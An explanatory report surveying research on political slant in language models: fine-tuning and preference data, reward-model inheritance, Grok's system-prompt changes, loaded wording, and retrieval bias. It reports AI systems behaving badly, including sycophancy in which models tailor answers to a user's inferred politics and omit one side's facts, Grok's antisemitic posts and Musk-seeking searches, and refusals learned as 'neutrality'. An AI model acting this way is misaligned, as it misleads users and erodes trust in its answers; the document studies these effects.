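Comparing finished models cannot show when an opinion changed, so Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout post-training and questioned each one. From 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, they kept questions that call for a value judgement and drew 50 on each of 11 topics. One of these 550 questions was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy gave five open-ended answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications, agreement was 92%.

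Researchers fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, on one of two datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. The models' stances changed early in training, sometimes by a lot. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

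The difference comes from the datasets. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the new "neutrality" therefore consisted of refusals that the fine-tuned model had learned from GPT-3.5.

These stances do not translate directly into left and right. A model that learned to be agreeable would support both immigration, a left-leaning stance in the United States, and the death penalty, a right-leaning one. The experiment is strong evidence that example responses set how readily a model takes a side, but weaker evidence about its politics.

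### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimisation methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses neither a reward model nor a comparison with the starting model, and its training signal fades once the chosen response is ahead by a set margin.

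Training on UltraFeedback mostly produced small changes. Neutrality on abortion, immigration and climate action fell under all three methods, by 0.13 on average. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had added to support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall effect as minimal to none, which fits abortion but not climate action.

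They attribute the small changes to the similar stances that chosen and rejected responses usually take. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style instead. Suppose both responses to a minimum-wage question say that the evidence is mixed, and the judge prefers the one with clearer paragraphs. The reward model learns to score clear paragraphs highly, but not to favour either view on the minimum wage. The reward advantage of either view is then close to zero, and since exp(0) is 1, the model stays at about 60 to 40.

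A small difference in reward between stances can still shift a model's opinions noticeably if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, meaning β in the reward formula is large. With β at 20, a reward advantage of only 0.02 would move a 60–40 split to about 69–31 at the optimum.

To test the explanation, the researchers built preference data with a deliberate gap in stance between the paired responses. They had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting response as chosen in one version of the dataset and swapped the labels in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the rewarded stance changed for the smaller Llama model, after its fine-tuning on WildChat.

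| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference optimisation can change a model's stances when the training data favours different ones. DPO moved the same model almost completely to either side of the abortion question. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly reverses the others. The abortion and climate figures do not fit this conclusion well, because on both topics the shift towards opposition was larger than the shift towards support.

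The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. The researchers followed recommended settings for each, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two, so some of its greater effect may come from larger training steps. They attribute PPO's stability to its penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more change. But PPO does not always preserve stances. It raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did, in the reported results for the Llama model first trained on Alpaca. The reported changes for the Qwen model trained on Alpaca are the same size as the Llama model's in every cell, although the timing figures differ. This suggests a copying error, so the immigration result needs checking.

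### What a reward model inherits

So far we have treated the reward as a measure of the judges' preferences. Developers make a reward model by retraining a pretrained language model to produce scores. Christian and colleagues investigated whether the reward model also retains anything from pretraining.

Researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 27 positive prompts and 27 negative ones, such as prompts about the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, models built on Llama ranked words about individual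 achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

The ten models had different makers, so the researchers also trained their own, using identical data and settings and changing only the starting model. The gap was widest at the beginning, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With more data, about 100,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions largely disappeared, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of training.

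This controlled comparison is good evidence that the starting model affects the reward, but it covers only single words about love and success, not stances on policy. Longer replies in earlier work followed a similar pattern, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with arguments about policy issues such as taxation.

If political leans behave the same way, the base model enters the reward formula twice, once as the base probability and once through the reward. In the 60–40 example, a reward advantage of 0.41 for view B would make the model even. If the judges' choices warrant that advantage, a reward model built on the same base might still carry over some of its lean and give B an advantage of only 0.2. The tuned model would then favour view A by 55 to 45, even though the judges' choices warranted an even split.

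### Why training for truth produced a left lean

An inherited lean is one possible explanation for puzzling results in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers suspected that subjective human preferences were responsible, so they trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones.

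The data came from four sources: encyclopedia facts, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts that language models had generated. Each source was paired with three sizes of the base model, Pythia, for 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

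Political content in the training data could have caused the lean, but it made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They then considered whether style could explain it. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might penalise those words and appear political. A simple model that saw only short word sequences showed the same lean on the generated facts, but its results had no consistent relationship to the lean on the other three datasets, and the researchers left the cause open.

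Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model cannot meet its developers' aims of honesty and harmlessness without leaning left. On this view, honesty means following the best evidence, and on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, claims that conflict with the evidence come more often from the right. Harmlessness, as developers define it, means avoiding discrimination and hate speech, an aim that overlaps with progressive morality. Developers' guidelines do not mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives give more weight.

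The harmlessness argument may well apply to commercial assistants, but it cannot explain Fulay and colleagues' result, because their truth-trained models had no harmlessness training. The honesty argument fits the lean on climate and energy better than the rest of the pattern. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values, and the models favoured the right-leaning side on taxation and the death penalty. Many of the test statements are about what a government should do, and these cannot be judged true or false using a science dataset.

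Pretraining is another possible cause. If Pythia had learned that scientific writing and left-leaning writing often appear together, then rewarding text that resembles science could also raise the scores of left-leaning statements, whether or not they were true. Ceron and colleagues report that Pythia's training data had about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. The test could also contribute. GPT-3.5 wrote all the statements, and it may have phrased the left-leaning ones in a more factual tone, even though it was instructed to match each pair in style and length.

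Fulay and colleagues varied the size of the base model but not its family, so every version was pretrained on the same text. Repeating their experiment on several families with identical truth data, as Christian and colleagues did for preferences, would show whether the lean changes with the base model. A change would point to pretraining, and no change would point to the truth data or the test statements.

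### Present after pretraining, set by fine-tuning

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned left on most policies before any fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning establishes a model's values. Hagendorff goes further, arguing that political bias seems to arise in post-training rather than simply from internet text.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Ceron and colleagues had models agree or disagree with statements and scored the balance between the two. Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely and counted neutral answers. Suppose a base model supports a higher minimum wage in 42% of answers, opposes it in 18% and is neutral in 40%. After fine-tuning on cautious examples, the figures are 14%, 6% and 80%. Among the answers that take a side, 70% are supportive both before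 and after, even though the doubling of neutral answers looks like a large change in values.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen an existing lean. Ceron and colleagues examined the two datasets used for OLMo 3's post-training. The supervised fine-tuning dataset had 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 6.28. The left-to-right ratio was 4.46 in the dataset for direct preference optimisation (DPO), while the highest in any pretraining collection was 2.55. Political documents were scarcer in the post-training data, at about 2.5% compared with 5.4% in the pretraining data, but more one-sided. On five of the eight policies, the supervised fine-tuning documents took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text.

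A left-leaning document in preference data pushes a model to the left only if the chosen response leans further left than the rejected one. If both lean left equally, the model learns nothing about politics from the pair, as in Bhatia and colleagues' account of ordinary preference data. The DPO ratio is based on a count of documents, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that both base models and finished assistants gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, though the skew was generally milder in the base models. Some of that difference may reflect ability more than opinion. Base models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, which pulls their average stance towards neutral, so a model that only learned to answer the question would appear to express stronger opinions.

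Santurkar and colleagues found that base models sat closest to moderates, which does not contradict this either. They compared the models' opinions with those of American groups, whereas Ceron and colleagues measured distance from an equal split between support and opposition. Most likely, pretraining makes a model lean one way on many issues, and supervised fine-tuning determines how often and how firmly it expresses that lean. Fine-tuning can also reverse the lean. The 2025 comparison included a model deliberately tuned to the right, and its recommendations were mostly right-leaning.

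### Small datasets with wide effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on a few dozen or a few hundred examples from their own field. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether such narrow training changes the political opinions a model expresses on other subjects. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were in dry academic prose, with no partisan vocabulary or mention of parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

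The models' answers shifted on subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics data moved answers on other topics an average of 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them 0.168 to the left. More ordinary material had similar effects. Sixty-two questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift in either direction. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual complaints in terms of wider systems, moved the model 0.152 to the left.

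A language model scored the answers. Judge models from other companies gave nearly the same results, as did a test that only counted choices between two options. The shift was much smaller on Pew survey questions, where a partisan score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. It was also smaller in Gemma 3, an open model, with shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

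Even the balanced economics answers, used as a control, moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. Relative to that control, the right-leaning data had less effect than the headline figure suggests, and the left-leaning data had more. After right-leaning economics training, the model's score on a scale of extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views. It had apparently become more likely to go along with leading questions from either side.

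A smaller experiment suggests the same complication. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name teams from the American South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies gave noticeably different political answers from the original model, but their answers were similar to each other and had no clear political lean. For example, both became more supportive of abortion and of gun rights.

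Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, which the original model avoided, or made them less coherent. With only nine political questions and one training run for each set of teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest partisan shift. The results may also differ from those of Graham and colleagues because arguments for free markets appear near other political content in the pretraining text more often than the names of baseball teams do.

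Mixing an equal amount of general assistant data into the training data reduced the effect of fine-tuning unevenly. The left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten areas tested, while the right-leaning one still differed in only two. Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the prompt of the unmodified GPT-4.1. This reproduced most of fine-tuning's effect on economics answers and usually moved answers on other subjects in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by less.

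## How prompts and question wording change the answer

A model's tendencies come from its training, but the prompt affects which of them appear in an answer. Some of the prompt is hidden instructions from the company running the service. The rest comes from the user, whose wording often suggests a political leaning. Many services also store facts about their users, and a model can infer more from what they write.

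### Hidden instructions and the Grok cases

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its model. The best-documented political changes to a system prompt involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. The instruction produced source selection bias by design. Without those sources, an answer about who spreads misinformation could be accurate in every sentence but omit Musk and Trump.

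In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

In early July, xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then replied to a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Many observers connected the posts to the new wording, but xAI blamed a separate code update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Because several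 changes happened so close together, the posts are poor evidence for the effect of any one instruction.

A New York Times test is more informative because the reporters deliberately changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that they gave Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

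FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. A few sentences of instruction can therefore give a model a political slant within a day, but they don't move answers on every issue in the intended direction.

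A published system prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes a model's answers. Grok 4, released on July 9, searched for Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions, although nothing in its instructions told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* says the most likely explanation is that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company responded by changing the prompt. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, quotes one of the new lines, which told Grok to give its "own reasoned perspective" when asked about such preferences.

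### Loaded words and loaded premises

Supporters and opponents of a policy often use different names for the same thing, so a question can signal the asker's side without stating an opinion. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The study used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three closed ones.

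The researchers had a language model suggest pairs of contested terms, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and wrote two versions of each question that differed only in those terms. Both versions of one question proposed that the UK give military assistance to Ukraine.

| Part of the statement | Pro-Ukraine version | Anti-Ukraine version |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the aid | "the Ukrainian government" | "the Kiev regime" |
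| What the aid responds to | "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | "Russia's special military operation" |

Models rated each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and answered a matching open question in up to 50 words. Three of the ten models then scored those answers on a five-point scale of stance, without knowing which model had written each one. A pair of answers counted as a reversal if they fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint.

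| Models | Reversals, multiple choice | Reversals, open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Individual models differ widely from the averages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The closed models' advantage in multiple choice therefore comes from two of the three. The open-text column is closer to what a user would read, but it depends more on the scoring. For the open-weight models, the open-text rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scored the answers.

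In all ten models, answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, even where they did not cross the midpoint. In open text, the average difference between the two versions of the question ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 points. Random variation between repeated answers could produce some reversals, but would not push every model in the predicted direction.

These terms differ somewhat in meaning. "Unprovoked" makes a claim about who started the war, and a reader who accepts it has more reason to support sending aid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording. A model may be treating the user's description as information about the case. That is reasonable when someone describes a private dispute, but risky when the facts are public and the model could check them.

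Premises in the question had larger effects when models answered in open text. One question was "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", and its counterpart asked how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. The average difference in stance between answers to such paired questions ranged from 0.70 points for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large. Part of this gap arises because a "how" question calls for an explanation. But the user receives a one-sided account unless the model challenges the premise. Someone who asks how minimum wages destroy jobs could get an accurate list of mechanisms and never learn that many studies find small losses.

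### What users believe and who they are

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's stated or implied views. On political questions, users can reveal their views by arguing for a position or by mentioning a group they belong to, and models can respond quite differently to each.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's identity from that of their stated opinion. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas and a short, invented news item for each, with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules raised both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models then commented on each item in up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by Pew Research Center. Others included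 a first-person argument for one side, without clues to the user's identity, and the rest included both or neither.

Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows how far apart a model's answers were when the signal came from the right versus the left. A negative number means the model moved against the user.

| Model | Gap from the user's identity | Gap from the user's opinion |
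|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, those that responded more to a user's identity tended to respond less to the user's stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy. When a prompt contained both signals, the shift was smaller than the sum of their separate effects and close to the larger one. Sometimes the answers moved toward the user's identity even when the stated opinion pointed the other way. When a user from the group Pew calls "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's answers moved 6.9 points to the right.

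The content of the answers changed along with their scores. Judges found that 9% of answers omitted one side's facts when the prompt included neither an identity nor an opinion. This rose to 20% with an identity, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. Such omissions are informational bias, and users have little chance of noticing them.

Fu and colleagues describe the response to identity as stereotyping, in which the model infers a stance from a group label. Their prompts made this easy by describing the group's political profile and telling the model it was writing for a user in that group. The prompts also asked for an opinion, which a person looking for information might not do. The gaps are therefore better evidence of differences in what models respond to than of how much everyday answers shift.

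Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used shorter descriptions, such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", followed by the user's education and political ideology. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" moved answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, so in these prompts the models mostly responded to the user's stated politics and inferred little from demographics alone.

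Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, but a service may already have the information. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) gave ChatGPT either typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. The researchers supplied these views through custom instructions, which users write in their settings, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. They then started new conversations and asked eight questions, most of them on other subjects.

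Adding Republican or Democratic views to the custom instructions changed the model's suggestions when it was asked for three ways to improve America. With Republican views, the suggestions included finishing border barriers, supporting local school choice and setting term limits for Congress. With Democratic views, they included automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering and investment in clean energy. But answers about how climate change affects the world were much alike, and the choice of news stories had no clear relationship to the user's politics. Stored views seem to affect answers most when a broad question lets the model choose its topics.

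The researchers measured how similar two answers' wording was by dividing the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either. With custom instructions, the Democratic user's answers had an average similarity of 0.32 to those from an account without stored views, compared with 0.26 for the Republican user's. This fits a left-leaning default, but the study is small. The researchers collected one answer to most questions in each condition, and the news answers changed considerably from day to day even for the same user. The study also lacked a second account without stored views, which would have shown how much two answers differ by chance.

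### What happens to a questionnaire score

If a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking, so do the results of a test of its politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied one introductory sentence. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

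They then compared the models' answers with those of American survey respondents on 500 questions that divide the parties.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models, all of which leaned left by default and right for the conservative. On the political compass test, rescaled to run from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

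Introducing the asker as conservative moved the models' answers about eight times as far as introducing the asker as progressive, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of survey respondents. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to the models already answering as if the asker leans left. When prompted to guess which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

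This is suggestive, but a model with its own left lean might also guess that other people want left-leaning answers. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that models leaning further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. A model that starts further left also has more room to move right, whatever the reason for its starting point. The experiment clearly shows that the score depends on the asker, but it doesn't establish how much of the default lean comes from guessing who the asker is. The researchers do not dismiss that lean as an artefact.

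Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they varied the wording and premises of questions. Question versions favouring the side that models also took with liberal users moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, compared with 0.23 for versions favouring the other side. The baseline came from separate survey questions, so differences in content could explain some of this gap. Together, the two studies do not establish that models shift more easily to the right.

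Changing the prompt does not always change a model's stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them international disputes. It varied the prompts by adding opposing arguments, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question or changing its language. The stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. None of these changes altered any model's view that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. The study did not vary the user's identity, which had some of the largest effects in the other studies.

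### From forced choices to written answers

Most political tests of models have used forced-choice questions because they are cheap to run and easy to score. Röttger and colleagues' *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) questioned this approach and argued for more meaningful evaluations. Later researchers cite it for the finding that results change with the response format and the phrasing of the prompt. The models it tested are now out of date, but forced-choice tests still have this problem.

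Röttger and colleagues later built IssueBench, which tests models with realistic requests for writing help. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises its result as persistent biases that vary from issue to issue. This suggests that models remain biased on more natural tasks, and that a single position on a left–right scale describes this bias poorly.

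*Framing the Narrative* tested models in both multiple-choice and open-text formats. For the seven open-weight models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Loaded terms had more effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, while loaded premises had more effect in open text for eight. A multiple-choice questionnaire could therefore exaggerate the effect of a word like "regime" and understate the effect of a leading question.

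Open-ended tests have their own weakness because someone has to judge the text. When people checked 200 of the open-weight models' answers in that study, they agreed with the judge models about which side the answer took in 80.5% of cases. Some of the disagreement between formats may therefore be scoring error.

A political-compass score can still show whether a new version of a model answers the same statements differently under the same prompt. It also roughly indicates which side a model will favour when someone asks for its view without giving any context.

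The test score is much weaker evidence of slant in a synthesised answer. It averages responses to 62 statements, so a model that leans left on the economy and right on immigration can get the same score as one near the centre on both. The test has no neutral option, so it cannot distinguish a model that would push its view from one that would normally set out both sides. It also gives the model no documents to read, although Kim and colleagues found that a retrieved document can change a model's slant. Most importantly, a model can agree or disagree with a statement without choosing which studies to mention, and in a paragraph about the minimum wage, most of the slant may come from that choice.

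The score is also one point in a wide range. Bernardelle and colleagues had seven open models take the test while playing each of 200,000 invented people. Even without explicit political labels, the answers of the largest models covered up to 49% of the compass. Since the models were playing roles, this measures the range they can produce, and ordinary users will see a narrower one. A better test would use written answers to report both the default position and how far it moves for different users and wordings.

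### The same slant for everyone or a different one for each user

A model with a fixed default slant gives everyone answers that lean the same way, which would shift average opinion if readers adopted that slant. A model that adapts to its users' views gives conservatives more conservative answers and progressives more progressive ones, which could move the two groups apart without changing the average. A company's hidden instruction reaches all users of the service, so its effect would resemble that of a fixed slant.

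Real models do both, and the balance depends on how often they receive a political signal. Consider a hypothetical model with figures within Törnberg and Schimmel's ranges. Its answers are closer to Democrats' on 74% of questions by default, 90% for users identified as progressive and 30% for users identified as conservative. Suppose half of its users are progressive and half are conservative.

| Conversations with a clear political signal | Progressive users | Conservative users | Gap | Average |
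|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% | 0 points | 74% |
| 10% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6 points | 72.6% |
| 50% | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 67% |
| All | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 60% |

If signals are rare, nearly everyone receives the default lean. Once about a third of conversations carry a signal, the gap between the groups exceeds the average's distance from an even split. Following the signals can also offset the default lean for some users. When half of conversations carry a signal, conservative users get an almost even mix across their conversations, though each answer still leans one way.

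Experiments so far have measured how strongly models respond to signals of a user's politics, but not how often users give them. Most experiments state the user's politics openly, whereas a real signal may be a single loaded word, a premise in the question, or a remark that the service stored months ago. Memory features probably make signals more common, since one political conversation can then affect many later ones.

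To find out whether a model's fixed slant or its tendency to follow users' views has the larger effect, researchers would need answers from the accounts of real people whose politics they know. With the users' consent, they could put the same questions to each account several times, with stored information switched on and off, then repeat the test with questions in the users' own words. They would score every answer against one stated baseline. If the average is far from the baseline and the political groups receive similar answers, the fixed slant is the larger effect. If the average is close to the baseline but the groups' answers are far apart, following users' views is the larger effect. Switching off stored information would show how much of the gap between groups comes from it, and comparing the standard questions with the users' own would show how much comes from wording.

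## How retrieved sources and the model's own slant combine

When a service fetches documents before it answers, both the documents' slant and the model's default slant influence the answer. The combined effect depends on which documents the system fetches and how strongly the model responds to them.

### What deployed systems cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. The conversations dated from March to May 2025 and covered 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

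| Company | News citations going to its 20 most-cited outlets | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets, among those with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models relied most heavily on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%.

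Yang measured an outlet's lean by who shares its links, using data on more than 1.5 million Twitter users with known party registration. Most citations went to outlets that this measure places in the centre, including CNN and The New York Times, which many American conservatives would place on the left. Foreign outlets are scored by which Americans share them, so the scores are a poor guide to their politics at home. El País, Le Monde and the Russian site RBC account for 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points in OpenAI's left-leaning share.

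The near absence of right-leaning outlets is harder to dismiss, but an equal split between left and right is only one possible baseline. Yang cites a comparison by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to an AI search tool and found that the tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News. Much of AI search's lean may therefore come from ordinary search.

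An outlet's lean is only a rough guide to what any one article argues. A left-leaning newspaper can report a study that found job losses. Yang also did not score the answers themselves for slant. Users' preferences gave the companies little reason to cite different outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users tended to prefer longer answers, and their choices had no detectable relationship to the lean or quality of the outlets.

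The political subject of a search affects whether users see a synthesised answer. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes a study by Shir Weinbrand of more than 17,000 Google results pages, collected in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. Searches about political issues tended to produce longer explanations, often without prominent links in the text, while searches about political news and processes often produced shorter ones. For some searches, most often about political figures and sensitive topics, Google displayed a message that no overview was available, without giving a reason. The study suggests that people looking up a policy often get a long answer that is hard to trace to its sources, although it mapped only the format of the overviews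 and did not measure their slant.

### How ranking by similarity can favour one side

Cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), is a common measure of how close an embedder's list of numbers for a question, q, is to its list for a document, d. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about the minimum wage. The second is positive if the text is about workers' pay and negative if it is about employers' costs. An article on pay is (3, 1) and an article on costs is (3, −1). A neutral question, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.95 to both. A question about whether the policy lifts workers out of poverty might be (4, 1), which has a similarity of 1.00 to the article on pay and 0.84 to the one on costs. If the system passes only one article to the model, it will always choose the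 article on pay for the second question. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, looked for this tendency in six retrievers, five that compare embeddings and one that matches words. The retrievers searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning question about the same aspect of the same article. In one pair, the left-leaning question asked how a $10.10 minimum wage would benefit low-income workers "despite some job losses", while the right-leaning one asked about the costs to employment and small businesses.

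Every retriever favoured articles that shared the question's lean. The researchers scored each set of ten articles by subtracting the left-leaning share from the right-leaning share. The average difference between paired questions ranged from 0.023 to 0.045, out of a maximum of 2 if each question got only articles from its own side. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the differences equal roughly one replacement for every four to nine pairs of questions.

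The same tendency appeared with real questions from two Reddit communities, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. Differences in vocabulary explained little of the gap between the paired questions, but they could account for the whole gap on the Reddit questions in two of the five embedding-based retrievers.

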